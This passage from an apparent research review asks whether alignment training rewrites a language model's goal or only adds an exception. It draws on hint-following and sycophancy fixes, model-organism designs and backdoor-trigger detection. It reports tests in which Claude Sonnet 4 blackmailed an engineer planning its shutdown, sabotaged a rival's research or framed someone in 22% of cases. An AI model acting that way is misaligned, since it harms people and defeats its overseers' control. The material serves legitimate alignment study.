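Training on reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its answer, also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time with the inoculation prompt after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers deleted that reasoning and kept only the final answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format or the answers themselves.

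### Four fixes for following hints

These experiments measured behaviour alone. The consistency-training study by Gupta and colleagues is more useful here because it tested the same fixes on unfamiliar inputs and on the old circuit. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) shows the model a prompt with a hint and trains it to give the answer it gave without the hint.
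- Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the activations on the hinted prompt towards those on the prompt without the hint.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same with the attention heads' patterns over the question.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the hinted letter equally common with and without the hint.

RMCT samples 128 answers to each version of a question. If p is the share that give the hinted letter when the hint is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent, each answer to the hinted version earns

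reward = −(p − p₀)·(y − p)

where y is 1 if the answer gives the hinted letter and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hint raises the share from 0.2 to 0.7. An answer with the hinted letter earns −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15, and any other answer earns −0.5 × −0.7 = 0.35. The reward is zero once the hint makes no difference, and it never depends on whether the hint is right.

All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence suggesting an answer. The table shows how often the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one suggested by the hint. "Other hints" is the average for five kinds of hint that did not appear in training, such as a fake earlier answer attributed to the model or an argument for a wrong option.

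| | Gemma: trained hint | Gemma: other hints | Llama: trained hint | Llama: other hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained hint and worked less well on the others. On average, BCT seems to have had no effect on the other hints in Llama, but it raised the rate for arguments from 50.9% to 74.3% and lowered it for three of the other four kinds of hint.

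Part of RMCT's success in Gemma came from the model's habit of answering D, which it did on 54% of questions without a hint. A model with this habit appears to resist any hint for another letter. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for the habit, RMCT did about as well as BCT on other hints in Gemma, but it kept a clear lead in Llama.

How researchers read a model's answers can also create a false result. Gupta and colleagues initially took the model's answer from its first-token probabilities. In Llama after BCT, this method disagreed with the model's written answer on 19.7% of prompts and made BCT appear to make the model follow other hints more often.

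### Right hints and moved hints

Changing a hint to name the right answer makes it helpful while leaving the rest of its wording the same. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, both before and after training, and added a hint for either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training with ACT, Llama followed 66% of the right hints and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards it followed 18% and 15%. Across all the methods and both models, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

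The training does little to teach models to tell right hints from wrong ones, because a model can always meet the objective by ignoring the hint. Most of the training hints (80%) were wrong. Even when a hint was right, the BCT target was often a different answer, because the target was the model's own answer without the hint.

This result doesn't show which of the three changes took place. A rewritten model with z = v_new ignores all hints, a reweighted model gives them all less weight, and an exception with the condition "the prompt suggests an answer" also treats them alike. The result does count against one new goal, accepting hints only when they are sound. However, the models didn't know the answers to these questions, so they may have had little basis for judging the hints.

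Moving the hint is more revealing. Gupta and colleagues tested six wordings of the hint at four positions in the prompt and calculated R for each. Training had used only the first position.

| | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
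| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

ACT and AttCT removed nearly all hint-following when the hint came first and hardly any when it came last. After BCT, Llama followed late hints more than the original model did. Only RMCT in Llama worked well wherever the hint was placed. RMCT in Gemma also looks fairly robust, in large part again because of the model's preference for D. Under a stricter count designed to exclude this preference, it removed only 18% of hint-following when the hint came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

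The original Llama followed 38% of hints placed before the question and 64% of those placed at the end, so a uniform reduction in the influence of hints might leave more of the late ones effective. To check this, Gupta and colleagues compared only combinations of wording and position that the original model had followed at similar rates. In Llama, ACT still removed 82% of hint-following when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after them. RMCT removed 95% and 83%. New wordings made little difference when the hint came before the options, so ACT's fix depended far more on position than on phrasing.

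### The old heads after the fix

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the remaining errors still depended on a circuit for hints that they had found in earlier work. This circuit already exists after pretraining. They chose seven of its heads in Gemma and three in Llama. For each question where a hint still changed a right answer to a wrong one, they replaced these heads' activations at the answer position with those from the same question without the hint.

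This corrected between 59.8% and 91.0% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and the method. In the original models, it corrected 82% of errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12.1%. Most of the errors came from kinds of hint that training had not covered, but the result was similar for the trained hint alone, at 72% to 97%. Some of the trained-hint percentages are based on few errors, with only five for Llama after RMCT.

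The old circuit evidently remains in use where the fix fails. But the researchers patched the heads only on questions where the hint still worked, so the result doesn't show what the circuit does where the fix succeeds. There, an override could be blocking the circuit's signal, or the signal might be too weak to affect the answer.

The layer swap was a test of where the fix acts. The researchers divided each network into four blocks, two before the circuit, one containing it and one after it. They copied the fixed model's attention weights into the original model, one block at a time, and used questions where the original model had followed the hint. If h is the share of these questions on which a model still follows it, the share of the fix that a block reproduces is approximately

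(1 − h_mixed) / (1 − h_fixed)

where "mixed" is the original model with one block from the fixed model. If the fixed model still follows 20% of the hints and the mixed model follows 44%, the block reproduces 0.56/0.80, or 70% of the fix.

| | First block | Second block | Circuit | After the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BCT | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama, ACT | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
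| Llama, AttCT | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |
| Gemma, BCT | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
| Gemma, ACT | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |

For ACT and AttCT, the fix is mainly in the layers before the circuit. The rows can add up to more than 100% because either of the first two blocks alone may weaken the hint enough to change the answer. RMCT is missing because it also changed weights that the swap does not copy.

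A fix in the early layers may reduce what reaches the circuit without changing the circuit itself. Some evidence from Gemma supports this. On trained-hint questions that ACT and AttCT had fixed, the heads that read the hint attended to it about a fifth less, but on questions where the hint still worked, their attention to it fell by 2% or less. This is only a correlation, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included all six kinds of hint.

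### Predictions that failed

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched those predictions. They correctly predicted that every method would reduce the influence of correct hints and that the circuit would still carry the remaining errors in Llama.

Several of the researchers' predictions failed. After seeing the effect of hint position in Gemma, they predicted that moving the hint from the front to either place after the options would lower R in Llama by at least 30 percentage points for every method. RMCT's R fell by only 23 points when the hint came just after the options. They also expected the layers after the circuit to reproduce less than 15% of any fix they could test, but those layers reproduced 25% of BCT's fix in Llama, although the uncertainty range includes 15%. Finally, they expected the attention from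 Gemma's hint-reading heads to the trained hint to fall by at least 30% after ACT and AttCT. It fell by only 11% to 14%, so reduced attention in these heads may be only part of the explanation.

They also predicted that brief training on unrelated instructions would undo at least a quarter of each fix in Gemma. BCT lost 19% and the others lost 27% to 45%. But the training made the original model follow hints more often too. After subtracting that increase, none of these fixes had clearly weakened.

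Changing BCT's training data did not teach the models to judge hints either. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to make every target right. In Gemma, right hints still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the fix became weaker. Placing the training hints at all four positions made the fix work at the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama it halved the effect at the front.

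Some of BCT's effect did not come from learning about hints. As a control, the researchers trained Gemma on the same questions and answers with the hints removed. This reduced hint-following for the trained hint about two thirds as much as BCT did, but in Llama the same control increased hint-following.

### Which causal model fits best

A clean rewrite of the goal fits these results worst. Hints after the options still work through the old heads, often almost as well as before. A new goal that generalised weakly could explain some failures on unfamiliar prompts, but it gives no particular reason for those failures to depend on the old circuit.

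Gupta and colleagues favour an account close to reweighting, in which all four methods weaken the circuit's effect on the answer. But plain reweighting applies the same reduction to every input, so hints that the original model followed equally often should lose about the same influence. The reductions for RMCT in Llama are fairly close, at 95% and 83%, but those for ACT are far apart, at 82% and 17%.

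For ACT and AttCT, the results look more like an exception with the condition "the hint comes before the options". In the formula z = (1 − ck)·v_old + ck·v_new, ck would be high for early hints and near zero for late ones. It would also vary among early hints, since both methods worked less well when the hint came just before the options than when it came before the question.

The network may not contain a detector for this condition, though. An early hint can affect how the model processes every word of the question and the options, while a hint after the options can affect only the words that follow. ACT and AttCT train the model on how it processes the question. They may have stopped hints from influencing the answer through those words without stopping a late hint from influencing it directly. The hint's position would then act as a condition, with no component c for researchers to switch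 off.

Two more results fit this explanation. RMCT trains only on the sampled answers, and in Llama its effect depends least on the hint's position. Ordinary BCT trains mostly on the text of the question, but in one variant the researchers trained Gemma only on the answers. That variant removed 98% of hint-following when the hint was at the front and 85% when it was at the end, although every training hint was at the front. Ordinary BCT removed only 18% at the end. The variant also used a learning rate ten times higher and left out the general instruction data, so the cause is uncertain, but the result shows that a fix can work in positions the training data never included.

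The early layers may also reduce v_old itself, which would fit none of the three causal models. Researchers could check this by restoring the hint signal in a fixed model on a prompt where the fix works.

The evidence comes from two small models that answered with a single letter without reasoning first. The cheating model from He and colleagues writes out its reasoning, so a fix may affect it in more ways.

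### Training on reasons and on distant examples

In a statement of research plans, Lindsey remarks in general terms that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has also published experiments on the problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put a model in charge of a fictional task and give it an unethical way to succeed, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so these tests changed the task while keeping the model's values relevant.

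Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one such test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name should not affect what is ethical, so the earlier safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. If so, the safety training would resemble an exception that applies only in familiar situations, although they did not look for one inside the model.

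Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the test scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, but this lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

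But training on near-copies of the test scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Either an exception for scenarios like the test or a new goal that had not generalised would explain the pattern.

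Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on different data, chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. With 3 million tokens of these chats, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies of them, and better on the broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

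Training a model on documents that were not aimed at blackmail also reduced blackmail in the tests. The documents were texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The advice result is better behavioural evidence for a rewritten goal than success on near-copies. Advising a user and acting alone with tools have little in common on the surface, so an exception that covered both would need an abstract condition, such as "someone could gain by doing wrong". The result also fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, in which examples of good advice are evidence that the Assistant has good values. However, such an abstract exception is still possible, and reweighting could also carry over from advice to action by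 making the model's existing ethical reasoning count for more in every context.

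## Why the results so far leave the question open

Researchers have described the change that training makes to a model's behaviour as a wrapper, a gate, a bypass or a mask. The table lists the main studies and the causal models (rewriting, exception or reweighting) that remain compatible with each study's results.

| Study | Measurement | Researchers' label | Compatible models |
|---|---|---|---|
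| Jain and colleagues | Pruning, probes and retraining in letter-counting models | "Wrapper" | All three |
| Lee and colleagues | Toxicity vectors before and after DPO | "Bypass" | Exception, reweighting |
| Pandere and colleagues | Important heads and connections before and after instruction tuning | "Gating" | Exception, reweighting |
| Pandey | Heads shared by sycophancy and the judging of false statements | "Mask" | All three |
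| Tam | Political features and steering | "Mask" | All three |
| Gupta and colleagues, hint circuit | Head patching and attention swaps between training stages | "Tuning" | Exception, reweighting |
| Gupta and colleagues, consistency training | Moved hints, head patching and layer swaps | "Turned down" | Exception, reweighting |
| Loos and Eberle | Swaps of the key-value cache | Learned steering | All three |
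| He and colleagues | Retraining on the old behaviour | "Fragile" or "durable" | All three |

The labels mostly describe which parts of the model survived training, but parts can survive any of the three changes. A model with a new goal could still use its old letter count or its old signal that a statement is false.

Similarly, Pandere and colleagues would classify reweighting as "gating", but also an exception that left the important heads the same.

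### Behaviours that may not come from a goal

These studies measured behaviours such as following hints, writing toxic text and counting letters. A goal steers behaviour across many situations, so researchers also need to show that the behaviour they measured came from a goal. The prompts are often too narrow to show this. Of the 764 prompts that Pandere and colleagues used for Llama and Qwen, 532 were about which sport an athlete plays.

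Behaviours that look alike can also have different causes. The hint circuit that Gupta and colleagues found explains most switched answers in multiple-choice tests, but it plays only a modest role in sycophancy when models write free-form answers. Pandey similarly found that agreeing with a user's opinion involves many of the same heads as agreeing with a false factual claim, but the heads write almost unrelated directions into the activations in the two cases. Disabling these heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions.

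A fix could completely rewrite the mechanism for multiple-choice hints but leave other mechanisms unchanged. Researchers could then mistake this rewrite for an exception that applies only to multiple-choice questions.

### Overlap scores have no natural threshold

Pandere and colleagues set the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3 in advance, so they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards, but this doesn't establish what the cut-offs mean. For short false claims in Qwen, the overlap between the base and tuned models was 0.82 for the top 10 heads, which counts as high, and 0.54 for the top 20, which counts as ambiguous.

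Comparing the scores with chance doesn't help much. Two random lists of 10 heads would rarely overlap by more than about 0.05, so almost any similarity between the models looks significant.

A better baseline is the overlap between two analyses of the same model, which can be low. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, repeatedly searched for a circuit in GPT-2, starting from different random settings. With one search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when the circuit had to match all of GPT-2's output probabilities, and 0.064 when it only had to get the task right. The second score is below the 0.3 cut-off, which would therefore count GPT-2 as rewired even though the model had not changed.

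That search method differs from the one Pandere and colleagues used, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But without knowing how much two analyses of the same model overlap, it is hard to tell whether an overlap of 0.39 between Qwen's connections before and after tuning is low.

### Too few measurements on the same model

Checking for surviving features, examining the old circuit, retraining the model and testing it on unfamiliar inputs each leave different explanations open, so these tests are most useful in combination. Gupta and colleagues came closest to combining them in their consistency-training study, but they did not retrain the fixed models on examples of following hints or look for a feature that tracks the suspected condition.

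Pandere and colleagues report that five methods agree on gating, but all five examine the circuit, so they may amount to one kind of evidence. Two of them, path patching and disabling heads, were applied to heads that the first method had picked out, so they were likely to agree with it. A separate measure of each head's role supported the first method better, matching it for 55 of 60 heads.

Pandey used DPO to reduce sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, and gave control models the same kind of training on neutral examples. Pandey then checked whether a classifier trained to detect sycophancy from a model's activations could also detect false statements. Its score changed by less than 0.026 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, within the limit of 0.05 Pandey had set in advance. The internal signal for a false statement apparently survived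 the fix, which could happen under any of the three causal models.

Combining results from different models is risky because the model with the best retraining data reasons before it answers, while most models in the hint-circuit studies do not.

### Missing error rates

Almost none of the studies estimate their test's error rates by running it on models known to have an exception or a rewritten goal. How far a result can be trusted depends on these rates. Suppose a test reports an exception in 90% of models that have one, but also in 30% of models with a rewritten goal. If the two kinds of model are equally common, a report of an exception is correct 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the time. If the test instead reports an exception in 80% of models with a rewritten goal, that falls to 53%.

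The usual controls don't test whether a method can tell a rewritten goal from an added exception. Disabling random heads shows whether the chosen heads matter more than others. Comparing two identical models, as Kassem and colleagues did, shows whether a method reports a change where there is none. Researchers also know of specific sources of error, such as shared features that look new in a crosscoder and traces that narrow training leaves on unrelated text, but they have not measured how often these lead to the wrong choice between a rewritten goal and an exception.

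*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with a known answer. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. The cue is much like the condition that triggers an exception. By disabling components, the researchers confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network in six models. Their circuit-finding method then detected the difference in those models.

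Six successes are encouraging, but a much less reliable method would also be fairly likely to produce them. One that works only 61% of the time would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. The six models may also have been easy cases, since disabling components had already separated the two rules. None of them had a rewritten goal, so the result doesn't show how often the method would wrongly report an exception.

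### Many explanations for one small network

Even an error-free test could leave the question open if several explanations fit the same model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* investigated this with a network small enough that the researchers could check nearly every possible explanation. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

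The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network separately, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations that matched its activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

The researchers also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers tested two such algorithms, using interchange interventions to find where the network might compute their intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons. A perfect score on these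 interventions is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm a network uses.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. If language models behave similarly, a goal used in many tasks may be easier to identify than a habit measured in only one task.

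All XOR algorithms give the same answers, so the result applies most directly to an exception whose condition always holds. It is also a reason to be careful when looking for the condition inside a model, because there are many ways to match an algorithm to a network. Researchers could find a component that seems to represent the condition c even in a model without an exception.

### Redundant circuits in GPT-2

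Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 also has many circuits for the same task. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each got every answer right without the rest of the network. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in the two circuits combined.

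The circuits found in 20 searches had only 11 connections in common. Those 11 alone were more than 90% accurate, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Removing any one of those three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

As with self-repair, a researcher who removed one connection at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

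### Two ways of removing the same neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for similar problems in groups of neurons in pretrained language models. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered 10 questions about capital cities, each with two options. The researcher selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter and set them to zero. The right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on 10 new questions.

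The researcher then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals. This time the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model relied on, not information about a particular city.

The same could happen with a component suspected of representing an exception's condition. If setting it to zero brings back the cheating, the component might detect the hint, or it might supply a constant that the fix needs. Replacing its value with the one it takes on a prompt where the condition doesn't hold would help distinguish these two possibilities.

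The second experiment used chains of two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba, the main character. For each chain, the researcher chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. In three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains.

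The researcher tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of the twelve neurons. Often only a few neurons were needed to change the answer. Among the chains where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 chains where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. The researcher chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, a fixed model in which the right answer has only a small lead might seem to have many circuits that can restore the old behaviour, only because a small effect is enough to change its answer.

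### How much the choice of analysis matters

Researchers analysing a circuit must choose among many reasonable options. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices affect the conclusion, using GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. He varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, remove a connection, score a circuit and word the prompts, using only options from published software.

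Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the total number of analyses, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and Σ sums over the distinct statements. If six of ten analyses produce one statement and four produce another, F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53.

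The actual flip rate was 73.2%, and using the same scoring method throughout lowered it only to 59.4%. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, to a small circuit in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers mattered most, the flip rate was 27.1%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, at 38.2%, so the analyses did find something real about GPT-2.

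These figures come from one model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and about half of those that did used the same scoring method. Even so, if two reasonable analyses of the original model can identify different layers as important, a similar difference between the original and fixed models may provide no information about the fix.

### When coarse facts are enough

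To tell whether training rewrote a goal or added an exception, researchers need to know whether the old signal can still change the answer, and whether that depends on a condition. They may not need to find a unique circuit. If all valid explanations agree on these two facts, it doesn't matter which one researchers find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a similar view, that an explanation only has to predict a behaviour or let researchers control it.

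Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. Connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The different circuits each seemed to capture part of the same computation.

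Mahale disagrees, because the circuits in the August study did not give right answers on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as chance would predict from their accuracy. But this is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 51%, close to guessing, to 95%, depending on their size. At the top of that range, Mahale found 92% agreement, close to the 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% expected from two circuits that are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. The result shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but they could still reach the right answers in the same way.

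The reply works when the coarse fact is how the whole model responds to a clear intervention, and when different circuits and replacement values give the same result. Suppose raising v_old in the fixed cheating model brings back E when the hint comes after the options, but not when the hint comes before them. Any valid explanation has to account for that difference, whichever heads it includes.

It is also easier to show that an old goal still has an effect than to show that it is gone. Researchers can show an effect by finding one normal route from the old signal to the answer. To show that the goal is gone, they have to rule out every route, and the redundant connections in GPT-2 show how easily they could miss one.

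The reply fails when valid analyses give conflicting results about the coarse fact, as setting neurons to zero and replacing their values did. It can also fail when the condition is too fine for the analysis to detect. Makou and colleagues did not test whether their models used different computations at different token positions, yet the consistency-training fixes depended strongly on where the hint appeared.

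Coarse facts are least helpful when an exception applies to every input. If the two contributions of v_old always cancel, as in the worked example, a search that favours small circuits could drop both and keep only v_new. The goal would then look rewritten even though the old one is still in the model.

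## Experiments that could separate the two

To find out how often a test mistakes a rewritten goal for an exception, researchers need fixed models whose internal change they already know. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built comparable models for facts. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and a small Qwen3 model the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving 48 of the answers. In some copies, this training changed only the upper layers, so the facts were certainly still present in the lower layers. Other models had never learned the 48 facts.

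Kaleem scored each test by how well it told these two groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the models questions, including reworded ones, scored 0.51 to 0.58. Reading the activations and measuring how quickly the facts returned with retraining scored 0.65 to 1.00.

The same idea could be extended from facts to goals. The design below is a proposal that combines pieces of existing studies:

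1. Train one model organism to pursue a goal in several kinds of task.
2. From that organism, make fixed models with a rewritten goal, an exception and a reweighted goal, using several training methods for each.
3. Keep only the fixed models that behave alike on ordinary tests.
4. Give the same fixes to models that never had the goal.
5. Hide the labels from the researchers who will examine the models.
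6. Have those researchers study features, circuits, retraining and unfamiliar inputs separately, then compare each verdict with the label.

### One organism and three kinds of fix

The cheating model of He and colleagues is a possible starting point, but it already followed hints fairly often before that training, which covered only one kind of task. A better model organism would be trained to favour whatever an invented institute endorses in quizzes, purchases and code reviews. Before training, the model shouldn't favour that institute over any other. After training, it should also favour the institute's endorsements in a task left out of training, because otherwise it may have learned a few habits rather than a goal.

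Researchers should decide beforehand how strong the old behaviour must be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) required its model organism to give misaligned answers at least 15% of the time before further training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends judging organisms on several criteria, including how natural their activations are.

The reweighted model is the easiest to build. Researchers could find the attention heads that carry the endorsement and multiply their output weights by 0.2 for every input. Other heads might still carry part of the signal, so the researchers would have to check that endorsements lost about the same share of their influence in every task.

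To create the exception, researchers could train a LoRA correction with a switch, so that the model uses W + c·BA, with c = 1 in quizzes and c = 0 elsewhere. Setting c to 0 restores the organism exactly. A separate switch would be easy to spot, so they could then train a copy of the organism to imitate the switched model in every task. The copy would have ordinary weights, but researchers would be less certain of its internal structure.

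To create the rewritten goal, researchers could train the model organism to follow its own reasoning in every task, with endorsements in many forms and positions. The "rewritten goal" label is the least certain of the three.

Experiments should produce each kind of change with several training methods, because the method affects what researchers can detect in a model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation. Within each group of models, they matched how often the quirk appeared, usually to within six percentage points. A language model trained to describe another model's activations led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for models trained to imitate them. Changing the order of the training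 data made little difference for the one quirk they checked.

If only the exception models learned by imitation, a test could do worse on them for that reason alone. All three groups should therefore include some models trained by imitation and some trained directly.

### Matching behaviour

Kaleem set three limits in advance and kept the earliest checkpoint that met them all. A model could give at most 15% of the unwanted answers, had to keep at least 80% of its accuracy on other facts, and could become at most 20% worse at predicting ordinary text on a standard measure. Gradient difference, one of the three unlearning methods, never met all three limits in either model, so a matched experiment should report how many attempts failed and at which limit.

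Models that give the same answers can differ in their probabilities, so matching the answers isn't enough. Kaleem's GPT-2 that was never taught the facts gave the right city an average log-probability of −9. In the two models that still held the facts, the averages were −28 and −46. Even the smaller gap, 19, means a probability about 180 million times lower (e¹⁹). Part of this drop was general damage, since right answers also became less likely for people no model had learned about. But never having learned a fact wouldn't by itself make the right answer so unlikely.

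Fixed models might also be identifiable from their output probabilities. Researchers should measure how accurately a simple classifier can sort the models using those probabilities alone, and credit the internal methods only with the accuracy they add.

### Twins that never had the goal

A fix can have side effects unrelated to the old goal. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured such effects for methods that remove backdoors from image classifiers. They applied each method to a backdoored model and to a twin trained the same way but with almost no poisoned images. In the main comparison, seven of the eight methods lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from removing the backdoor would therefore have occurred whether or not the model had one.

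The twin in the proposed experiment would see the same endorsements as the organism during training, but with honest answers. Both would then get the same fix, and researchers would calculate

effect tied to the old goal = change in the organism − change in the twin

Xu and colleagues warn that this subtraction is hard to interpret when the two models start at different levels. The subtraction therefore works best for measures such as general accuracy, on which the organism and its twin should start at the same level.

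The twin doesn't have to be exact. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) looked for traces of added documents in the language model OLMo 2. The ideal reference was an otherwise identical run without those documents, and a reliable test with it needed 13 pairs of examples. A run with the same data mixture in a different order provided 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over chance, and the test needed 14 pairs. With an earlier checkpoint as the reference, it needed 87. Xu and colleagues also found that starting two runs from the same random seed did not make their comparisons more precise, so several twins are probably more useful than one exact twin.

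*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much the reference can matter when researchers search changed weights for a condition. Khilar measured how strongly the weight change responded to each token in the vocabulary. The rankings from two clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw signal was unrelated to a trigger. The table below shows where a token from one trigger ranked among 49,152 tokens in three backdoored models.

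| Reference | Rank in the three models |
|---|---|
| The base model | 20, 168, 250 |
| An ordinary clean fine-tuned model | 12, 37, 24 |
| A same-seed twin, after correcting for normal variation between clean models | 2, 2, 2 |

The last row also benefits from the correction, so the improvement isn't due to the twin alone. Training settings affect the results too. Two clean models gave false alarms when trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

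This kind of search can suggest a condition, but only an intervention can confirm it, because the weights behind a token's high rank may not control the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had read to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked.

### How to know that a goal was rewritten

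Researchers have to label each model by how they built it. If they label a model "rewritten" because its old circuit no longer matters, the circuit test will match the label by definition, and the experiment will be circular.

Researchers could build small agents with an explicit goal variable. A maze agent could have one part that gives every colour and shape a score and another that plans a route to the object with the highest total. Researchers could then rewrite the goal by replacing the scores, add an exception by using different scores only in certain mazes, such as those with a striped floor, or reweight the goal by averaging the old and new scores in every maze.

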